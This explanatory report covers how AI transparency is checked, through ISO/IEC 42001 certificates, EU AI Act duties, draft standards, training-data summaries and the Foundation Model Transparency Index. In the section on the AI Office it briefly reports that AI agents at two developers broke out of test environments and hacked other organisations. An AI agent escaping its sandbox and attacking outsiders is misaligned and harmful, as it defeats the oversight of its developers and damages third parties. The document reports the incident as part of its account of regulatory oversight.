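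An auditor asks who owns the notice and finds a named manager. The version on the website matches the one in the document register, and the manager approved it in January, as the bank's procedure requires. The link works in all ten refusal letters the auditor tries. The notice covers every topic on the bank's own list, and everything in it is true.

The applicant who scored 571 opens it and learns nothing about why the bank refused the loan.

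A conscientious auditor might well see the problem, but has to record a nonconformity against a specific requirement. If the bank's procedure required a notice that an ordinary applicant can understand, the auditor could cite that requirement, although someone would still have to decide what counts as understanding it. If the procedure requires only that the notice be accurate, approved and up to date, the auditor would have to argue that it falls short of the control's general wording. Noting an opportunity for improvement would be easier, but the bank can ignore it.

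Auditors check whether an organisation keeps its own rules, so an organisation with more ambitious rules has more ways to fail. A bank that promises every applicant a plain-language explanation within two days can receive nonconformities for breaking that promise, while a bank with a vaguer policy avoids them. The standard sets minimum requirements, but the audit gives cautious organisations a reason to promise little beyond them.

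### A common list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, the list of possible disclosures that ISO (2025) published in November 2025, could make such promises more definite. It is a taxonomy, or systematic classification, with four levels:

- The context level covers society and the environment, including labour practices and consumers' needs.
- The system level covers intended purposes, limitations, uses to avoid, logging, and how the developer tested the system.
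- The model level covers the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and the procedure for building it.
- The dataset level covers where the data came from, how someone prepared it, and its known biases.

The parts are modular, so if the bank had bought its model from a supplier, its documentation could refer to the supplier's description of the model and add a description of the credit-scoring system around it. The bank would still need its own account of suitable and unsuitable uses, because the supplier's might discuss uses unrelated to loans.

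A catalogue description of CEN-CENELEC's edition recommends the taxonomy for audits and conformity checks, but according to the text itself, its elements "do not necessarily apply to all use cases and systems". An auditor can use the taxonomy to notice that the bank's file omits biases in the training data, and to ask why. But the taxonomy specifies no minimum set of disclosures, so the gap alone doesn't show that the bank has failed. A complete file also doesn't show that its contents are accurate or that anybody could use them.

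If the bank adopts the taxonomy, auditors can check the bank against it. Suppose the bank's documentation procedure lists 30 elements from ISO/IEC 12792 and requires an entry for each in every model file. A missing entry then breaches the bank's own procedure, and an auditor can record a nonconformity. Two auditors would probably agree that an entry was missing, but they could not agree as reliably on whether the bank had provided "appropriate information". They would still have no common way to judge the quality of the entry on biases.

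### Which AI companies hold certificates

Several leading AI developers say they are certified. Manfra (2024) announced an accredited certificate for Google Cloud in December 2024, and Google now describes Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Customers who want certification for their own use of Copilot can rely on Microsoft's certificate for part of the work, but they need an assessor to examine their own controls.

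Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had issued its accredited certificate. It described the certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes "Transparency measures to provide appropriate information to users and stakeholders". The certificate's scope is harder to establish. An Anthropic support article lists the certificate among credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers readers to another page for consumer products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date of October 21, 2025 but no scope.

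OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models, and displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, has a table showing which products fall under which audits. The table has columns for information security and privacy but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

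ServiceNow, a business software company, has a fuller public statement that lists the AI products its management system supports, its role as both producer and provider of AI, and the version and date of its statement of applicability. A customer could cite that version when asking which transparency controls ServiceNow excluded. The descriptions from the four larger companies do not identify any excluded controls.

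Schellman (2024) became an accredited ISO 42001 certifier in September 2024, ten months before the AI-specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, appeared. Google Cloud's and Anthropic's first certificates also predate that standard, so only the general rules for certifiers applied to them.

### Lessons from older certificates

Research on older management-system standards provides some evidence on whether certificates change what organisations do. Researchers call it symbolic adoption when an organisation obtains a certificate but does not use the procedures in its daily work. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China with certificates under ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. All the firms had passed an audit, but they differed in how thoroughly they had put the standard into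 practice. This depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected from customers.

Loan applicants have less leverage than a large company buying software from ServiceNow, which can send questionnaires and threaten to go elsewhere. Applicants cannot inspect the bank's procedures, and most will never learn that the bank has a certificate.

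Other research is more favourable. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, complied with the law better than those without a certificate. The study adjusted statistically for the possibility that well-run facilities are more likely to seek certification. A certificate can therefore go with real improvement, even though ISO 14001 also certifies a management system and sets no pollution limits.

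Environmental regulators already measured success through inspections and records of violations, and plant managers knew that documented procedures alone would not satisfy an inspector. AI transparency mostly lacks such an outside measure. Researchers therefore could not easily repeat the study for ISO/IEC 42001, and companies have less reason to fear that someone will expose any difference between their procedures and their practice.

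There is still a good case for certification. Most of the deeper tests of transparency depend on records, such as old model versions and complaints, that a badly run organisation may not have kept. An organisation is more likely to keep them if an outside auditor asks for them every year and can withhold a certificate. Certification also gives staff who want better documentation an argument to use with their managers.

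### What the bank's certificate would establish

A reader of the bank's certificate should first check that its scope includes credit scoring, since the bank might have certified only its customer-service chatbot. The reader should then obtain the statement of applicability to see whether the bank included the six transparency controls.

If it did, the certificate is reasonable evidence that the bank has a technical file, logs and a procedure for informing people, and that staff mostly followed these procedures in the cases the auditors sampled. It is also evidence that someone at the bank is responsible for each of them.

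An auditor may have confirmed only that the refusal letter used the approved template and went out on time, so the certificate is not evidence that the letter gave the right reasons. It also does not establish whether the bank obeyed the law. According to a note in NABCB's checklist, a management system certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and a separate European standard, prEN 18286, covers quality management under the AI Act.

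The certificate also stays valid when the bank replaces the scoring model. The bank has to tell its certifier promptly about major changes to its management system, such as a reorganisation or a new approval process, but a new model that went through the usual procedure doesn't change that system. The auditors may first hear of the new model at the next surveillance visit, and they may not sample it.

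## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems, and who checks it?

The EU AI Act's most detailed transparency duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking or border control. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, so the bank's scoring model is high-risk.

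Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while others fall on the deployer, who uses it. The bank is both because it built the model for its own use. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard on quality management, treats deploying an in-house system for internal use as putting it into service.

Nobody has to meet these duties yet. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the start dates that lawmakers set in July 2026. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of August 2, 2026, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to delays in preparing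 technical standards.

If a system is already in service on the starting date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that launches its model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely. If the bank instead puts a significantly redesigned model into service in early 2028, the duties apply.

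### Three duties

The Act requires the bank to document the model, log its operation and give deployers instructions for using it. An assessor can check some parts of each duty against a list but has to use judgement for others.

| Duty | Can be checked for presence | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Version number, signed and dated test reports, a copy of the declaration of conformity | Whether the file explains the design choices adequately, and whether the performance metrics suit the system |
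| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic recording of events, and logs at least six months old (a minimum set by Article 19) | Which events are "relevant", and how much traceability is "appropriate" |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Contact details, intended purpose, accuracy figures, human oversight measures | Whether the system is "sufficiently transparent", and whether deployers can understand the instructions |

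#### Technical documentation

The provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes into service, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The documentation must show that the system complies, in enough detail for an authority or outside assessor to check. Annex IV lists the minimum contents under nine headings, from a general description of the system to the plan for monitoring it in use. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

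Some entries are hard to assess even when they are present. The file must describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a scorecard that adds up points, a table of the points would be enough. For the bank's model, however, "parameters" could mean the forty inputs or the thousands of numbers it learned in training. If it means the inputs, a chart of their average importance would complete the entry but would not explain why the applicant scored 571.

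Annex IV could also make transparency more testable, because it requires the file to include the metrics that the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other relevant requirements. Article 9 requires providers to test systems for compliance, using metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Read literally, this covers Article 13 as well, so the bank would have to choose a measure of transparency and a pass mark. It might choose the share of loan officers who interpret a sample of scores correctly. But the Act prescribes no measure, so the bank could instead choose the share of fields in the manual that contain text, and an authority would have to argue that this was inappropriate.

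#### Logging

A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring once the system is in use, and help deployers monitor its operation.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for any other system.

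The bank's logs lack the time of day, which kept the bank from reaching level 2 for accident investigators under IEEE 7001, but Article 12 does not specifically require the time for credit scoring. It is harder to decide whether the logs support monitoring. If applicants' incomes drift from those in the training data, someone could find this by analysing the logged inputs, but the system does not record the drift as an event. One assessor might accept that, while another might expect an automatic alert.

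The six-month minimum is easy to check but short. An applicant refused a loan in March who complains in November might find that the record has been deleted. Article 19 also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is arguably much longer for loans that run for years, and other laws may extend it. Banks must also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law.

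#### Transparency and instructions for use

Of the three articles, only Article 13 concerns whether people can understand the system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers.

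This is more definite than the ISO/IEC wording about "appropriate information" for "relevant stakeholders", because it identifies the reader and what that person has to do. An assessor could give the bank's loan officers some scored applications and see how they handle them. But the Act does not specify how well the officers must do, or what counts as interpreting a score. Suppose every officer knows that 571 is below the cut-off and means a higher predicted risk of default. One assessor could reasonably consider that sufficient. Another could reasonably expect officers also to recognise when a short time at the current address has lowered the score of someone who has just moved for a secure job, because otherwise they cannot tell when to override it.

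The word "correct" gives an assessor a clearer basis for judgment, because an inflated accuracy figure would breach Article 13 even if every required heading was present. Adding detail makes the information more "complete" but less "concise", and the Act leaves the provider to balance the two.

Article 13 does not clearly oblige the provider to build an explanation feature. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such capabilities could argue that it has nothing to describe. But the system would still have to be sufficiently transparent, and an authority could reply that nobody can use such a system properly. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* says explainability techniques can help providers meet several parts of the article.

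Article 13 does not directly entitle applicants to anything, because they are not deployers. Its requirement for concise and comprehensible information would therefore not apply to the 46-page notice that passed the bank's ISO/IEC 42001 audit, unless the bank also gave the notice to its loan officers. Other articles cover explanations for people affected by a decision (Article 86), notices telling people they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) and documents about general-purpose models (Article 53).

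### Two ways to assess a system

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service. The Act has two main procedures for Annex III systems.

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. The bank would verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then use its own technical documentation to assess whether the model complies. It would also verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the model match the documentation. Annex VI is only four short points long and has no rules on how to sample records or on separating the people who build the model from those who assess it.

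The Act requires less quality management work from the bank than from most providers. If the bank complies with EU financial services rules on internal governance, the Act treats most of this duty as fulfilled. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents.

The bank then signs an EU declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility", applies the CE marking also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the model in an EU database. In ISO/IEC 17000 terms, this is a first-party assessment followed by a declaration. The registration must include the instructions for use, and it is public because only certain law enforcement, migration and border-control systems go into the database's non-public section. A consumer group could therefore read the bank's instructions to its loan officers, but not the technical documentation or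 the logs.

The procedure in Annex VII involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It has full access to the training and test data where relevant, and it can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out its own. It can also access the trained model, but only if that is necessary and all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years, with periodic audits.

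If a bank's technical documentation describes a different model from the one in use, a notified body could find the mismatch. Under internal control, the bank has to find it itself.

### Why the bank needs no outside assessor

Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Only biometrics, the remaining area, can involve a notified body. Systems in regulated products such as medical devices follow those products' existing procedures, which sometimes involve an outside assessor.

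The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This suggests that limited capacity is part of the reason the Act relies on internal control in those areas, since outside assessment of every recruitment tool and credit model would require many assessors with skills that are still scarce. A provider also knows its own system best, and it takes legal responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration.

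A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it applies standards that the EU has recognised for the purpose. If no such standards exist, or the provider applies them only in part, it must use a notified body. The bank can assess itself whether or not standards exist. When nobody has yet defined "sufficiently transparent" for credit scoring, the bank will be the first to interpret the phrase, and it benefits from interpreting it generously.

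National authorities can check afterwards. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the bank must provide the documentation needed to demonstrate conformity and give access to the logs under its control. But the authority needs a reason to look, such as a complaint, and an applicant who has never seen a useful explanation may not know there is anything to complain about.

The Act is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about changes to the model, because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If the bank had described quarterly retraining in its original assessment, it could often retrain the model without assessing it again. Under internal control, the bank itself decides whether a modification is substantial.

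### What standards would add

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

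Suppose a cited transparency standard required a plain-language manual and a training session for loan officers, and the bank provided both. If an authority then found officers misreading scores, it would have to show that the model was not sufficiently transparent even though the bank had followed the standard. Without the standard, the bank would have to show that the model was sufficiently transparent. A weak standard could therefore make the bank harder to challenge without making officers better informed.

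The standards are voluntary, but a provider that applies none of them must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed its content and cited it. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act.

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, are writing these texts in a joint committee called JTC 21. Two standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should record events, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, is a European standard tied to the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one fits it to the Act and supplies the annex that can create a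 presumption of conformity.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Text available free |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management under the Act | Draft for comment in October 2025, cited as a final draft by May 2026 | The draft for comment, on the Greek standards body's website |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft for comment in May 2026 | Contents, scope and some definitions |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft by June 2026 | Contents, introduction and some definitions from an earlier draft |
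| prEN 18229-2, in one listing | Transparency | No stage listed | A two-sentence description |

The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard. National standards bodies review the text during the comment stage, called the enquiry. Neither logging standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026.

The logging drafts could settle some of the doubts about the bank's logs. iTeh Standards' sales page for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which includes a free sample, shows that the draft lists triggers for logging, such as unusual inputs, model drift and human intervention, and separates required from recommended information. An auditor could use such a list to question the missing drift alert, although whether every system needs one would depend on the draft's full wording. According to the introduction, nobody can fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging has costs and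 can slow a system down.

prEN 18229-1 links its general requirements to levels of traceability and groups the events to log by purpose. The groups include hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after launch, and help for deployers, which closely follow the purposes in Article 12. Another clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log. An auditor could therefore check whether the bank had reviewed its list since the model went live, as well as whether the logs contained everything on it.

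Even the number of the transparency standard is uncertain. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from a project that supports European standards experts, lists prEN 18229-2 as the part on transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from Serbia's standards body, uses the same number for a 2025 draft on accuracy and robustness, whose comment period closed in January 2026. StandICT.eu describes the scope in almost the same words as the May 2026 draft on logging, while the Serbian entry's description is older and longer, so the committee may have renumbered the series in between. Neither entry gives a stage for a transparency draft, so an assessor cannot safely treat the comment period in the Serbian entry as progress on transparency.

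The draft standards are also harder to access than the Act, which anyone can read for free. iTeh Standards sells the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, and the free sample of prEN 18229-1 ends in the definitions, before the traceability levels and events. A charity helping someone refused by a bank could read in the Act that the bank needs "appropriate" logs, but would have to pay to find out what the standards count as appropriate.

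### From legal duties to checks

Without finished standards, researchers have tried to derive checks directly from the Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements. Seven follow the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper splits the 11 into 48 narrower requirements and matches them with 66 verification activities, drawing on standards, an IT auditors' manual and scientific papers.

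Each activity is either a control, which checks a process, document or safeguard, or a test, which gathers empirical evidence about how the system behaves. Their tables list 53 controls and only 13 tests. Five of the 13 tests concern robustness and safety, where engineers have long had methods such as stress testing. All four record-keeping activities are controls.

Transparency has six controls and two tests:

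| Activity | Type | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Local interpretability | Test | The system gives understandable explanations using recognised techniques |
| Saliency maps | Test | Visual tools highlight the relevant regions of an input |
| Model cards | Control | Standardised documentation of the model exists and someone maintains it |
| Datasheets | Control | People can get documents on the data's origin and composition |
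| AI identity notices | Control | Users know when they are interacting with AI |
| Disclaimers | Control | The provider discloses limitations and assumptions |
| Risk communication | Control | The system communicates known risks and uncertainties |
| Understandable language | Control | Plain language explains technical terms |

The local interpretability test matters most for the refusal letter. The recognised techniques include feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. Saliency maps are mainly useful for images and would add little for forty numerical inputs. The bank would pass if it used a recognised technique such as feature attribution and put the results into readable sentences. The assessor does not have to check that card balances and time at the current address produced the 571. Buscemi and colleagues define a test as evaluating behaviour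 "under specified conditions", but the local interpretability test specifies no conditions or pass mark, so it works more like a control. The check on plain language does not require anyone to ask a reader.

Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a starting point for others to extend, not as prescriptive or exhaustive. It is useful for organising evidence because an assessor can see at once that, for example, a bank has model cards but no test results. However, it wrongly attributes the duty to keep automatic logs to Article 18, which covers documentation, instead of Article 19.

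One example of the mapping is an intrusion detection system at Scania, the Swedish truck maker. The system monitors traffic on a vehicle's internal network and flags patterns that suggest a cyberattack. Its explainability measures are SHAP, a feature attribution tool used to validate which traffic features contributed to an alert, and logical rules that engineers can read. The documentation covers training data, assumptions and risks.

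The case shows that a team can fill in the framework for a real system, but it is weak evidence that the checks work. Many entries describe something to be done, such as providing a datasheet, and the notice telling people that AI is active is planned for "future deployments". The paper reports no measurements of whether the SHAP explanations were accurate or whether engineers made better decisions with them. The check on understandable language does not appear in the Scania results. Unlike loan applicants, engineers investigating an attack also have the training and access to question an explanation that looks wrong.

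### Can a technical standard protect a right?

EU product law traditionally sets the results a product must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to standards. This works well for lifts, because engineers can agree on how much weight a cable must hold. But how much a loan officer needs to understand before refusing someone credit is partly a question of fairness, which engineers have no special authority to decide.

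Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if, among other reasons, harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". It can do so only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a standard covering the same requirements and no such reference is likely within a reasonable time. Once the Commission has cited a weak transparency standard in the Journal, it can therefore no longer use this power to replace that standard.

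Using standards may still be better than the alternative. The European Commission argues that they give providers legal certainty, and Buscemi and colleagues warn that without shared methods, the same duty could lead to materially different checks in different countries. The Commission also says JTC 21 includes experts from industry, society and academia, who can apply to join through their national standards bodies. Taking part requires time and expertise, which large companies can supply more easily than consumer groups. Public funding may narrow that gap. StandICT.eu has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work on information technology standards in general.

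The CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18286 lists several procedures for verifying how a provider has handled risks to fundamental rights, including consulting the people affected or civil society organisations, testing in real-world conditions, and review by independent experts. For example, the bank could ask a debt-advice charity to read its refusal letters. This approach is sensible because measurement alone can't settle the question, but the list doesn't require any of these procedures. It appears in a note to a definition and begins with "can include", and the annex on consultation is guidance. An auditor could establish that the bank met the charity, but would need to compare the letters from before and after the meeting to see whether the bank had changed anything.

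## How are disclosures about general-purpose AI models checked?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The bank's scoring model does only one job, so it is not general-purpose. Suppose the bank adds a chatbot, built on an outside developer's language model, to answer applicants' questions about their refusals. Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out what that developer has to disclose.

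These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks compliance, and outsiders can check whatever developers make public. Unlike a high-risk system, a general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment or CE marking.

### Who sees what

| Disclosure | Who can see it | Main contents |
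|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power, energy use |
| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Intended tasks, licence, input and output formats, how to integrate the model, type and origin of the training data |
| Copyright policy | The AI Office, on request | How the developer complies with EU copyright law |
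| Summary of training content | Everyone | The sources of the training data, on an official template |

National authorities can also ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The technical documentation for the most capable models, which the Act says may pose "systemic risk", must also cover the developer's safety evaluations. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from the requirements in the first two rows of the table but not the other two.

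The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which merges the two annexes into one list and marks whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. An assessor can easily spot a blank field. Some entries, such as the number of parameters, have a single correct answer, but only someone with access to the model can confirm it. Assessing others, such as the reasons for design choices, requires judgement.

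The bank would receive only the items marked for companies like itself. It would learn how much text the model can process at a time and, in general terms, where the training data came from. Article 53 requires this information to give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But Annex XII does not list error rates, so the developer could complete every field without telling the bank how often the model invents a reason for a refusal.

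Outsiders can partly test the copyright policy. EU law lets developers mine online text and data unless the rightholder has reserved the right in a machine-readable way. A website owner can do so in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, and then check the server's logs to see whether the developer's crawler avoided them. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody has settled what else counts as a machine-readable reservation. If a photographer reserves the right in the site's terms and conditions, two assessors could disagree about whether the crawler broke the rule.

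### The public summary of training content

The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. In July 2025, the AI Office published a six-page template for it with three sections: general information about the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer processed that data. For material scraped from websites, developers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of data collected, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

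If a crawler collected text and images from two million domains, the list would contain 200,000 of them. A photographer with a small portfolio site would probably not find it there, and could not tell whether the developer had used the photographs. The AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it will not check whether particular works went into the training data. Copyright holders have to prove in court that their works were used.

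Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on dataset size and composition. The Act's recitals support a looser approach, since they call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The AI Office also had to weigh developers' trade secrets against the public's interest. But developers are unlikely to get a broad range wrong, so the requirement is easy to meet and the disclosure is not very informative.

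### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template for these summaries into a test with 242 questions. An assessor marks each answer sufficient (1), partially sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and multiplies the mark by a weight for the question's importance. The marks are combined into two percentages with letter grades, one for transparency (the average of clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and one for usefulness (the average of accessibility and comprehension).

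A January 2026 search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
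| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The low grades are a little harsh, since Microsoft had not labelled the document as an Article 53 summary. It also did not have to publish a summary until August 2027, because it released Phi-4 in December 2024.

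A well-completed form scores well on the test whether or not its answers are true. "Correctness" is one of the dimensions, but the assessors read only the summaries and had no training data to compare them with. False answers could even raise a score, because answering "no" to a question such as whether the developer used synthetic data (data generated by AI) removes the follow-up questions from the calculation. Hugging Face answered "yes" but put some of its information in the wrong field, and scored 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness in that section. If it had falsely answered "no", it would probably have scored 100% for transparency.

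It is also unclear whether other assessors would give the same grades. One evaluator scored each summary, then went through the scores with a second evaluator. They recorded no disagreements, but the second evaluator did not score the summaries independently.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The same research group had found 39 by August 7, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group's preliminary count of 20 missing summaries excludes older models with the 2027 deadline.

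### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only encourage developers to comply. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act also allows fines for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information, so developers have more reason to be careful with the confidential file than with a public one checked by an outside grader.

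Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the companies included developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security and the access they give to outside evaluators. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

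In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. On December 6, however, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

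The AI Office therefore used its power to ask questions within a month of getting it. How thoroughly it can check the answers is less clear. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, which could help a small team decide where to look. If the bank found that its chatbot's developer had left out required information, it could report this to the Office.

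### Two California laws

California divides similar duties between two laws, both in force since January 1, 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares disclosures like these to nutrition labels, whose clarity policymakers hope they will match. A laboratory can check a cereal's label by measuring the sugar, but a reader of an AB 2013 summary has no comparable way to check the data. The law lists topics to cover but provides no official template, so developers' summaries are also harder to compare than those in the EU.

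California's SB 53 covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This prohibition is similar to the honesty requirement in IEEE 7001's definition of transparency. To enforce the prohibition, the state's attorney general would need evidence from inside the company that a published statement was false.

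### A checklist run by outsiders

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from outside, without any legal powers. Foundation models are much the same as general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure, so it is much more specific than a request for "appropriate information".

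The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a chance to respond before publication. In 2023, researchers scored ten companies on public information and sent them the results to contest. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 developers to submit their own reports, and 14 did. In 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. For six of the 13, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, they had to gather the information themselves, using AI agents to search and people to review what the agents found.

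| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The editions are not directly comparable, so the rise in average scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025 may not mean that companies became more open and then less so. Much of the 2024 rise came from letting companies disclose new information in their reports. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. It may have fallen partly because Mistral put less effort into the Index, rather than because it was less open with everyone else.

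Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure rather than changes to the indicators. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A disclosure can also reveal very little. AI21's 2024 figure for emissions was between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A company earns a point by publishing something that meets the indicator's definition. The researchers do not measure the emissions or inspect the training data, so a false figure could earn the same point as a true one.

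A few indicators make it easier for others to check a company's claims. One covers whether the company has released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its capability tests. Another covers whether it has measured how much of the test material was also in the training data, because a model may do well on questions it was trained on. No company disclosed this overlap adequately in 2025. A company could therefore earn a point for publishing test results that readers had no reliable way to interpret.

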